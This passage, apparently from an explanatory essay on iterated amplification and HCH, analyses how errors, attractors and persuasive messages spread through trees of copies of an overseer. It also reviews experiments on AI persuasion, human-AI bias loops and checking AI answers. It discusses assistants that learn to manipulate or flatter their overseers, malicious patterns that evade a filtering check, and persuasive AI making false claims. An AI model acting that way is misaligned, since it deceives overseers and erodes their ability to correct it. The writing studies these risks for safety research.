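Now suppose that each bad answer gets past the node that reads it with probability s. Each level has ten times as many nodes as the level above, but their failures have to get past one more reader, so on average 10s times as many reach the top. If readers catch half of the bad answers, an average of 0.1 failures reach the top of a seven-level tree and 2.4 reach the top of a nine-level tree. If they catch 95%, the average stays below two in a million however deep the tree gets. A tree can keep growing safely only if its readers catch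 more than 90% of bad answers, at least against failures of this kind.

### Voting

The simplest way to catch bad answers is to ask several copies and take the majority view. If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, at least two will fail on the same question about 0.03% of the time.

But exact copies of H that read the same words will give the same answer, unless chance plays some part in how they think. The vote helps only if someone varies the wording, the order of the evidence or something else about each copy's situation.

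Some weaknesses will remain despite that variation. Suppose half of H's 1% failure rate comes from questions that fool every copy, and the other half from bad luck. Voting removes nearly all the failures due to bad luck, but the total never falls below 0.5%, however many copies vote. On a question that H usually gets wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

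In Christiano's own, more elaborate version of the vote, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks one of the most popular. This relies on honest copies being able to recognise good proposals other than their own, because they may not all propose the same one. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If copies with good answers can't agree with each other, no vote can get the failure rate below 1%.

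A malicious copy that is much cleverer than the other two can also do damage without getting its own proposal chosen, by voting for an honest proposal with a flaw that the honest copies are unlikely to see. Long plans are harder still, since each copy may have a different plan in mind. Once the group takes the first step of one plan, only the copy that thought of it may know how to continue. Christiano answers that the copies would have to write a shared plan that any of them could continue.

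These difficulties are real, but they all concern a group in which someone still has sound judgment. If every copy of H thinks of a stored mind as a record, the copies will vote unanimously to delete half a million stored minds.

### Attractors

A shared weakness can also grow as messages pass through the tree. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, describes this using *attractors*, a term from mathematics. In HCH, an attractor is a fairly small set of messages such that a person who receives one will send out another from the same set. Very sad text would be an attractor if reading it reliably made H write more of it.

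This definition works best for questions going down the tree, because the first question a node asks depends only on the message it received. An answer coming back up also has to address the question, and probably no small set of answers would reproduce itself for every question. Steiner therefore uses a looser concept for answers, the *probable attractor*, which reproduces itself with high probability but may eventually die out.

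An attractor has to repair itself to last. A precise pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would be a terrible attractor, because it would stop working if one person got a detail slightly wrong. Overconfidence is much sturdier. A node that reads a confident summary of the star plan will tend to write another one, and may remove any doubt that has crept in. The overconfidence can persist even if the wording changes completely. For this reason, Steiner expects the strongest attractors to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11".

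Attractors can be good. Careful answers might encourage the next node to be careful, and a tree can only finish if it settles into a state where nodes stop asking questions. But Steiner sees no reason to expect all good reasoning to end up in a single attractor, whatever the question.

Using copies of one person should make attractors larger, meaning that more messages lead into them, as well as stranger and longer-lasting. In an ordinary office, an overconfident report may eventually reach someone who distrusts overconfident reports, but if H doesn't distrust them, nobody in the tree does. The messages are also narrow. A person who gets carried away can remember the next day what they used to think, but a fresh node knows only what the message contains.

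Another researcher objected that this argument proves too much. People's own research could also end up in a strange attractor, and if people can find a good solution, reliable copies of them with more time should find it too. Steiner agreed that ordinary human life probably has attractors, but thought HCH was different because of its single personality and narrow messages. The other researcher suggested putting many people in each node, perhaps the whole AI safety community. Including the whole world would be a mistake, because dangerous AIs might then influence the people inside. A mixed group would help if its members had different weaknesses, but members of a community who read the same work and admire the same people may share many weaknesses.

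In a reply to Udell, Steiner said that adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate but probably won't turn up unless something powerful is searching for them. Attractors turn up without a search, although changing the system may be enough to remove them. Udell was persuaded, and said that the seizure lights and their equivalents in text were exactly what the paper had meant. On this view, the designers of a closed research tree should worry less about a magic phrase than about flattery, alarm or excessive agreement.

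### A simple chain

Here is a simple model, with invented numbers, of how attractors and repair compete. A message, either clean or distorted, passes along a line of nodes. Each node distorts a clean message with probability a and repairs a distorted one with probability r.

In the long run, messages are distorted as often as they are repaired. If a node distorts a clean message with probability a and repairs a distorted one with probability r, then the distorted share d satisfies a(1 − d) = rd, which gives d = a/(a + r). The table starts with a clean message and uses a = 0.001, so a node distorts one clean message in a thousand on average.

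| Steps along the line | Share distorted if r = 0.2 | Share distorted if r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 43% |
| Long run | 0.5% | 50% |

H makes new mistakes at the same low rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often H notices an existing mistake. If H never notices one, r is zero and the distorted share eventually reaches 100%, however careful H is with clean messages.

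As the top row shows, a seven-step experiment would find 0.4% in one case and 0.7% in the other, so it would need a lot of data to tell them apart. Steiner makes the related point that attractors matter only if the tree is deep compared with the time it takes to fall into them. They also have to be large, since thousands of tiny attractors wouldn't push the answers in any particular direction.

The model leaves out a lot. A real node reads ten answers and can compare them, which should raise r if some are undistorted and disagree with the distorted ones. The model also treats every step alike, although a late node with very strong assistants might be either better at finding mistakes or more easily persuaded by polished ones.

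### Messages that spread because they are good at spreading

Nodes can't pass on everything they read, and they don't choose what to leave out at random. In an exchange with Dai, another critic of HCH described a node far down the tree that ignores its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, the next node passes it up. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and whenever two reach the same node, the more gripping one is more likely to continue. The final answer could therefore contain an argument selected from a huge number for being gripping, though nobody intended that selection.

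A modest advantage at each step can add up. Suppose that 1% of the messages at the bottom of a seven-level tree are alarming, and that nodes pass on an alarming message 90% of the time and an ordinary one 60% of the time. After seven steps, about 15% of the surviving messages are alarming. If an alarming message also includes a reason to spread it, such as a claim that everyone above is in danger, it is more likely to keep its advantage when nodes rewrite it.

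Some of the alarming messages about the star plan, such as "This plan deletes people", would deserve to reach the top. But if H can't tell true alarms from false ones, this kind of selection favors both equally.

Christiano's *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* takes the problem seriously. As Shah summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter, selection among ideas passing through 10¹⁰⁰ humans should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans, and so could be very dangerous. Just as evolution had no goals but produced creatures that do, a pattern of messages could come to behave as if it had a goal, even though every node that carries it is trying to help.

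*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses evolutionary theory to model populations of beliefs in AI models. Each belief has a true value and a separate score on an alignment test. With repeated testing, deceptive beliefs can displace the alternatives. The simulation doesn't measure how often a human would pass on a bad argument, but H's approval is also a test, and a message can pass it for reasons other than being true.

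Dai wasn't convinced that the problems of human organisations carry over to HCH. In real organisations, people have different interests and their time is expensive, whereas copies of H want the same things and could, in theory, provide almost unlimited labour to check and coordinate the tree's work. The critic answered that selection works whatever people intend, and that startups of about twenty people who basically shared a goal still had plenty of coordination problems. Those startups, however, didn't have almost unlimited labour to check their messages. Dai was also sceptical about HCH but thought the critic was more confident than the argument justified.

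Another reader suggested letting the nodes run experiments, since ideas spread most easily through persuasiveness alone when nothing else tests them. This would help with much of the star plan. If a node claims that the copying machine makes no errors, running the machine will prove it wrong. But no experiment can test the claim that the machine's defective copies don't count as people.

Training could make this worse. A model that learns to predict H does better when H is easy to predict, and Steiner worries that it could learn to send messages that push H into an attractor where every reply is predictable. The problem would start in the model but exploit a weakness in H. Steiner thinks preventing it might require expensive training data in which actual humans do much of the work.

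### Philosophical luck

H might try to escape an attractor by deliberately looking for arguments that would change H's mind. Steiner thinks this could backfire. A wide search will turn up both good arguments for a radically different outlook and whatever is best at converting H, and H has to judge the results with the outlook H already has. Steiner guesses that this seriously limits how deep or adventurous such a search can safely be.

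Steiner's version of HCH gives each copy of H about two weeks, which is little time to change its philosophical outlook. If H is in an unproductive frame of mind when the process begins, every new copy starts in it too, and it will affect both how H splits up the question and how H interprets the answers. Steiner concludes that HCH is "highly subject to philosophical luck".

Suppose that, the night before the copies are made, H reads a novel narrated by a copied mind that fears deletion, and wakes up thinking of stored minds as people. If H had spent the evening restoring a broken laptop from a backup instead, the copies might all start out thinking of stored minds as files. In ordinary life this would hardly matter, because H would have other evenings and other books. In the tree, every copy starts from the same morning, which protects H from years of fatigue but also keeps that one evening's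 influence from fading.

Steiner admits that much of this is a gut feeling about how good people are at philosophy. A careful H might notice that the novel was still on their mind and correct for it. The designers could also compare copies made on different days, which would reveal views that depend on mood but not a view that H has held since childhood and never had reason to question.

### A random walk, or a process that corrects itself?

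A corrupted judgment could also spread between rounds, since each new model learns from answers that the last one helped to produce. Stuart Armstrong, whose early critique compared H to a king with all-seeing ministers, calls the rounds "a random walk in the space of minds". Each step meets some imperfect local standard, but nothing in the process defines where it should end up. He therefore sees no reason to expect the final result to be good.

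Armstrong argues that an agent can be aligned in one job and not in another. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Each round of amplification gives the model harder tasks and more options, so good behaviour on the old tasks is weak evidence about the new ones.

Armstrong also describes how H could push the process off course while believing it was the moral thing to do. Suppose H reaches a sensible view about copied minds in round ten but doesn't trust the H of later rounds, who will have far more power and may not appreciate the details. H asks the assistants for wording that will lead the later H to the right conclusion, and tests it on another copy. The next model learns from this work, so it learns to manipulate overseers. A selfish H could do the same.

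How far errors accumulate depends heavily on whether anything corrects them. Suppose each round moves the process's values one unit in a random direction. The typical distance from the start is 10 units after 100 rounds and 100 units after 10,000. If each round also undoes a tenth of the existing error, the distance levels off at about 2.3 units. A random walk may underestimate the drift for copies of one person, because their mistakes may all point the same way. If each round moved the values one unit in the same direction, the distance would reach 100 units after 100 rounds, or level off at 10 with the correction.

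As Udell reported, Christiano expects deliberate correction to outpace accidental corruption as the tree grows. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, replying to Yudkowsky rather than Armstrong, Christiano writes that misalignment doesn't "magically happen" but comes from specific optimization pressures, which the method tries to leave out. This is a good answer to the idea that the process will drift for no reason, but a weaker one to the concern about competition between gripping messages, an optimization pressure that can arise without anyone adding it.

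*Universality and consequentialism within HCH* proposes a defence against that pressure, and the Alignment Newsletter explains how it works:

1. The tree answers a question and keeps a transcript of the work.
2. A second, filtered tree looks for the best argument that something in the transcript is wrong. It treats the transcript as untrusted.
3. The filtered tree then decides whether that argument is good enough to reject the transcript.
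4. It does the whole check three times. If the majority finds a problem, the system returns a special symbol instead of an answer.

The filtered tree uses the same check on its own work. Suppose a computation turns malicious with probability ε, and the check needs k times as much work, so that each check fails with probability kε. A bad answer gets through only if at least two of the three checks fail, so the risk is roughly k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, the risk is about one in ten billion. If k is 1,000, the risk is about one in a million, the same as without the filter. Voting works better here than on open questions, because the copies only have to agree on yes or no.

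This calculation assumes failures that don't depend on the input. For inputs that reliably corrupt H, the hope is that a malicious pattern has to run on top of well-meaning humans, so a filtered tree too small for the pattern to take hold in could examine it piece by piece. The pattern also has to contain some information about why its attack would work. Christiano hopes the filtered tree can be *universal*, which roughly means that it has all the knowledge contained in the computations it checks, and so would recognise the attack. Shah wrote that he particularly didn't understand this part and wanted a concrete example of malicious optimization running on top of HCH.

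Even a working filter looks only for malice. It could catch a message secretly designed to take over the tree. But if H was restoring that laptop the night before, the copies in the filter will also think of stored minds as files. They will read about the half a million deletions and approve the transcript all three times.

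## What do experiments show about human judges who work with AI?

How far a bad judgment spreads through the tree depends on how easily a message can shift H and how often H notices a mistake. Nobody has measured either in a tree of copies, but researchers have measured similar things in ordinary people who work with AI.

These experiments' results matter for H in different ways. One conversation may shift someone's judgment for an hour, many conversations may gradually change a person who remembers them, and people may have a bias before they see any AI output. Gradual change can't build up in the copies of H, because they start fresh, but it can in the living H, who has to keep supplying training examples.

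### One conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest trials of AI persuasion. In these trials, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues from a list of 707 with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the model then argued for that position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people ended up agreeing 9.4 points more than a control group did. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

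Nodes in the tree exchange written messages instead of chatting, which would weaken the persuasive effect but not remove it. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. But many of the claims were false. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the models were persuasive.

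One of these experiments closely resembles the thousand drafts of the star plan. At each turn, an open model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier participants' reactions, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. Selecting replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. With more advanced commercial models, persuasion rose by only about 0.6 points, possibly because their replies varied less.

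*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also reports a second set of trials, with 6,923 people, that compared AI with the most persuasive humans the researchers could recruit. These were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and researched them in advance. They were also coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

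| Persuader | Shift compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up".

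Most of the effect faded. A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the shift remained. In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

This is reassuring about the living H, who can wait before judging an argument, but much less so about the copies, which answer while the influence is still at full strength.

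These trials don't show that AI can convert people. A shift of a few points means someone is slightly more in favour of a policy, and even a shift of 14 points may leave the rest of their outlook unchanged. In the most dramatic result, 48% of people who opposed a position at the start supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. But this measure counts anyone who moves from 45 to 55 as having changed sides, and such a person may never have felt strongly. The researchers didn't test whether anyone became dishonest or stopped cooperating, which is what Christiano means by an attack.

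Small shifts can still matter when H has to say yes or no. If H leans 55 to 45 toward treating stored minds as people, a 14-point shift against it reverses the verdict. H could easily start near the middle on such an unfamiliar question. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more).

In these trials, paid volunteers discussed familiar British policies with a stranger whose job was to persuade them. H's assistants would have instructions to help, and H could ask another assistant to argue the other side. But if the assistants had learned to get H's approval, they might behave more like those persuaders than we would expect from their instructions.

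### A person who remembers

The experiment that comes closest to a round of amplification is about sad faces. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran it in three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
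2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. It answered "sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged 300 sets, giving their own answer before seeing the model's. Between the first 50 sets and the last 50, the share of "sad" among their own answers rose from 50.7% to 61.4%.

The new people had learned the model's bias. They weren't copying its answers, because they hadn't yet seen its answer to the set in front of them. No such bias built up when people took the model's place. Participants also changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. Part of the effect came from believing that it was an AI. When the researchers told another group that the model's answers came from a person, the share of "sad" answers reached only 55.3%.

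This result supports giving each copy of H a fresh start. Over the first 50 sets, people's answers were less than one point from an even split, so a copy that stopped there would have picked up almost none of the model's bias. The living H, who might review assistants' work for months, is more like someone near the end of the experiment. A fresh copy could still give way to an assistant that disagreed with it, since that can happen in a single answer.

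Glickman and Sharot also found out why the model exaggerated the bias. When they trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "sad", its answers had a bias of exactly three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight lean toward "sad", it answered "sad" every time. With no pattern to learn, the model could match the most labels by always giving the slightly more common answer.

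H's answers about copied minds could be noisy in this way. Suppose H calls the deletions a repair 53% of the time, for no reason that a model can detect. A model trained to give H's most likely answer would call them a repair every time. This step isn't value drift, because the fault is in the model. But in the next round, H would see what looked like a settled opinion, and the 33% figure suggests that H might often defer to it.

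Working with AI can also make people more accurate. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5, while working with a biased one made them more biased. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them equally. H therefore couldn't rely on feeling influenced to tell when an AI was biasing its judgment.

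A third experiment tested something closer to a social judgment. The researchers showed people pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. In 85% of the pictures, the manager was a white man. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

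None of these tasks required moral reasoning, and the researchers didn't test how long the biases lasted. They also ran only one round of the loop. A second round would have required training a new model on the answers of the people who had learned the first model's bias.

People who grade AI outputs may also change their standards as they go, which Shreya Shankar and colleagues named *criteria drift* in 2024. Graders need criteria to begin with, but they work them out partly through grading. Someone reviewing settlement plans might start by checking the budgets and realise only after the twentieth plan that they care whether the settlers can leave. Such changes are often learning, which would be lost if the reviewer started afresh.

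In fact-checking, researchers can tell whether such a change is an improvement. Jain and colleagues found that raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the group gained practice, which they could measure because they already had high-quality labels for which sentences were accurate. If H's answers about copied minds changed by the same amount in six months, the change alone wouldn't show whether H had become wiser or had absorbed the assistants' way of talking.

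### Beliefs and values in real conversations

In a study of real-world use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For value judgments, the warning sign was a user handing moral decisions over to the AI, for example by telling it "I only trust your ethical guidance".

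About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Personal topics were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

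The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some users, for example, regretted sending personal messages the AI had written for them because the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers detected no distorted value judgments.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, and regret was one of the main signs they could look for. Someone whose values had shifted would not regret the change if they approved of their new values.

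Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential for distortion. A model that predicts which replies people will prefer, and can be used to train assistants, sometimes favoured such replies too, even though it had been trained to promote helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If assistants are trained on H's approval, they could learn to take over H's judgment because H likes it when they do. The share of these conversations in user feedback also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the change may partly reflect which users chose to send feedback.

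*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 experimental study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI can make people less willing to take responsibility and to repair conflicts with others. It also increased their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. These effects are worrying in an overseer, because the loop relies on H to admit mistakes and to doubt the assistants when something looks wrong.

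### Checking an AI's answers

H can know that the assistants are sometimes wrong and still fail to notice when they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that an AI model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions. People were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

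Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no reliable difference overall, but these participants did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Asking for the other side may therefore help H where help matters most, though this finding comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis.

A second study gave people much more time. 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They all saw GPT-4's answer first, and half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check that answer. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answer also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers who did.

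Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This still happened when they could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer may contain many true statements, and people may have trusted its conclusion more each time they confirmed one of them.

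H could make the same mistake with the star plan. The fuel estimates, route and launch dates are all right, so H becomes more confident in the line "correct the copying errors". Since people bring this bias with them, fresh copies of H would all have it. Recchia and colleagues expect a similar effect even when an assistant doesn't state its conclusion, as long as evaluators can guess what it would answer.

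An earlier study had found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but the advantage shrinks as models improve. In a late round, H may know almost nothing about the star plan that the assistants don't, except what H cares about.

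The researchers also tried something like distillation by training GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best human researchers had worked. The resulting model did no better than GPT-4o did when simply asked the questions. One small attempt is little evidence about distillation in general, but it shows that training a model on records of good judgment doesn't necessarily give it that judgment. The models in these studies were also old, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions on GPT-4's list were likely to help.

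Jain and colleagues got better results by choosing which cases people judged and how much of the AI's work they saw. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised it further to 91.3%.

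On these difficult sentences, the quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it made raters less accurate than they would have been alone. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations alone stopped helping, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate overall.

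This is a good reason to give H quotations and measurements instead of conclusions. But the method also has to identify the cases where H should take over. Jain and colleagues could identify them because the fact-checker's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, which they knew from sentences with established answers. Questions about copied minds have no established answers, so an assistant's confidence can't be checked in the same way. If it were 99% confident that the copies are only records, the question would never reach H.

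Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary partly because humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on questions about human preferences. That is true of what people prefer at the moment, but it isn't necessarily true of what they would endorse on careful reflection.

### Several rounds with unfamiliar questions

None of these studies combines several rounds of amplification, overseers who start fresh each time, and questions outside human experience. The table shows how close each one comes.

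| Study | What it bears on | Did people's responses train a model that new people then used? | Were the questions outside human experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One-time influence | Yes, in some conditions, but to make the AI persuasive | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One-time influence | No | No |
| Glickman and Sharot | Change in people who remember | Yes, once | No |
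| Sharma and colleagues | Influence within one conversation | No | No |
| Recchia and colleagues | Bias from the start | No | No, though most participants didn't know the subjects |
| Jain and colleagues | Bias from the start, and change with practice | No | No |

AI safety researchers have started to treat human judgment as a subject of its own. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that training depends on human judgments at every stage, yet the properties of those judgments remain "strikingly under-examined". Their paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues for a research programme and does not report an experiment. It names five bottlenecks, all of which the star plan would run into: biased judgment that depends on context, disputed values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited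 expertise for checking an AI's work.

A small version of the missing experiment seems possible. One group could judge simple cases about copied minds, and a model could learn from their answers. A new group could then use that model to judge harder cases, and the cycle could repeat for five or ten rounds. To measure how much of any change came from the cycle, a second series of groups could judge the same cases without a model. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between the final groups would require roughly 1,600 independent answers from each.

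They would also need something to compare the final answers with. Glickman and Sharot knew that exactly half of the sets of faces were sad. For questions about copied minds, the closest substitute might be what some of the same people concluded after a month of reading and discussion without the model.

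## Does a fixed base overseer keep values in place?

One argument for keeping H fixed is that a fresh copy has little time to pick up an assistant's bias. Another is that every round returns to the same person's judgment, however much work the tree does. Suppose the designers choose a careful, kind person and make every copy from that person's state on one Monday morning. Assistants may write the summaries, but copies of H still split the questions and combine the answers, so a strange new value survives only if those copies repeatedly accept it.

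Before they build anything, the designers can also ask this H about thousands of cases, look for subjects that make H careless or upset, and choose someone else if they don't like what they find. H's test results don't go out of date as an ordinary employee's would, because H doesn't change. If someone finds a fault in round forty, they can search the earlier rounds for every answer it affected, because every copy had the same fault.

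### The same H with different helpers

A fresh copy remembers nothing from earlier rounds, but those rounds can still affect its answers because it reads messages from assistants that learned from them. Let T be a table of the assistants' answers to every possible message. If H answers every message and can look up anything in T, H's answers form a new table, F(T). The rule F never changes because it depends only on H, but the tables can still change a great deal as F is applied repeatedly to give F(T), F(F(T)) and so on.

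If messages have a maximum length and H always responds to the same inputs in the same way, there are only finitely many tables, so the sequence must eventually settle on one table or repeat a cycle. Keeping H fixed therefore means the process can't keep reaching new tables forever, though it could take an extremely long time to settle or start repeating. Keeping H fixed doesn't guarantee that H would endorse the table or cycle the process ends in.

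Suppose the assistants report how much a copied settler counts compared with an original one, starting at 100%. H has no firm opinion but thinks assistants tend to overstate, so H writes down 95% of whatever figure they give. The next assistants learn H's figure. After fifty rounds, a copied settler counts for about 8% of an original one, even though H did the same thing in every round and no single change looked large.

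Now suppose that in each round H first decides, without the assistants, that copies count fully, and then averages this with the reduced figure. H's independent opinion keeps the answer from falling below 95%, however many rounds there are. H has many independent opinions about water but few about copied minds, so H will rely on the assistants most on the questions where an independent opinion would help most.

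### From water meters to settlers

H's rules can also stay the same while their consequences change. In round one, H judges the city's water plan and learns that half the meters in a batch give wrong readings. H recommends replacing the faulty ones, which is obviously right.

In round ten, H judges a plan for a hospital where half of a batch of patient records are corrupted. H recommends checking that the backup is recent, then deleting the corrupted records and restoring them from it. In round thirty, some of the AI assistants that run a port have started making mistakes, and H recommends resetting them to an earlier version. That is probably right too, although a few people might ask whether the assistants lose anything by being reset.

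In a late round, half of the settlers' records come out slightly wrong. H recommends deleting those and copying the good ones again.

In all four decisions, H has followed the sensible rule of replacing a faulty copy from a good one. H would still give the same answer about the meters. An auditor who compared the decisions would find them consistent and could easily take this as evidence that H's values had held, even though H might, on reflection, be appalled by the last one.

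Testing H in advance helps only if the tests include something like the last case. Suppose H gives good answers to 10,000 questions about faulty equipment and damaged files. At the usual 95% confidence level, H's error rate on similar questions is below about 0.03%. But if a fifth of the questions in a late round are of a kind that nobody tested, H's overall error rate in that round could be as high as about 20%.

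Since every copy is the same, the testers can keep adding cases after round one for as long as the project runs, and they could pause before each round to test H on the sort of question it will raise. This would catch some problems, but someone would still have to think of the settlers before they come up and know what a good answer would be. The testers could mark H's answer about the meters right or wrong, but they might only learn what H thinks about the settlers.

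### What freezing H would cost

If a fixed base overseer, H, kept values perfectly in place, H's mistakes would last as long as the process did. People choosing a fixed overseer in 1800 would probably have picked someone who thought women shouldn't vote, and that person's copies would still think so today.

A copy of H that changes its mind can pass on its new view only in writing, with a message such as "I thought about this for two weeks and now believe that the stored settlers are people. Here is why." The next copy has to judge this message using H's original views, and an attacker could write the same message. If H ignores such messages, the process can't reach any moral view that H didn't already hold, but if H trusts them, a bad argument can spread from copy to copy. A wise H would judge each message by its reasons, but it is uncertain whether H can judge reasons about copied minds.

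Researchers disagree about a similar problem in *imitation learning*, which means training a model to act as a person would. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* points out that a model of a person automatically contains that person's values, as long as it keeps acting like the person in new circumstances and over long runs. In a related exchange, a critic objected that people go on learning for years, while a model trained only to imitate them doesn't. Developers could add a way for the model to keep learning, but what it learned might change its values, so they could no longer argue that it was safe because it only imitated a person.

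H's designers face much the same choice between keeping H from learning, which will leave H further behind the questions with every round, and letting H learn, which will gradually make H a different person from the one they tested.

### A frozen person, a learner or a group

H doesn't have to be one person. In the discussion of Udell's paper, Collman thought H would more likely be a group of researchers with software and outside experts to consult. Udell agreed that a group with bylaws might resist dangerous ideas better, but hadn't studied the question. The table compares a frozen person with two alternatives.

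| Base overseer | What it protects | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen person | The values H started with, and the usefulness of old tests | The process, to every blind spot H had on the first morning |
| A person who learns between rounds | Moral learning, and the memory of earlier answers | The person's values, to months of influence from the assistants |
| A changing group with rules | Decisions, from any one member's moods and weaknesses | The choice of new members, and the meaning of the rules in cases nobody foresaw |

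A person who learns could notice the circularity in the choice between the Small, Mixed and Equal settlements. But by round thirty, that person may have approved so many resets of AI assistants that they see the settlers as one more batch. The designers could keep a frozen copy of the person from the first morning and ask it the same questions. Disagreement between the two would be a useful warning, but someone would still have to decide whether the living person had learned something or drifted.

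A group is more likely than a single person to include someone who objects. Suppose one person in five would see the deletions as killing. A frozen H chosen at random has a 20% chance of seeing them that way, while a panel of nine people, chosen independently, has an 87% chance of including at least one person who does. The panel can then require a large majority for anything irreversible.

Changing the members creates its own problem. If the panel replaces one member each round, none of the founders will be left after nine rounds. If the panel always picks the candidate who seems most sensible, and the assistants write the candidates' references, the panel's views could change completely without any member changing their mind.

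Rules would slow this drift, but the panel has to interpret them. A rule against killing people to save resources doesn't protect the settlers if the panel classes them as records. Collman pointed out that a model may later meet stronger reasons to break a rulebook than any it met in training. Some models would still follow the rulebook and others wouldn't, and there are clearly cases in which a person ought to break it. But if the panel can set its rules aside in those cases, it can also be persuaded to do so by a bad argument that sounds good.

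The group also takes the most human time of any option, because several people have to work on each training example. A frozen person would probably be enough for something like the water plan, but the extra time seems worth spending before a decision that could delete half a million people per settlement.

### Handing over to a slightly wiser self

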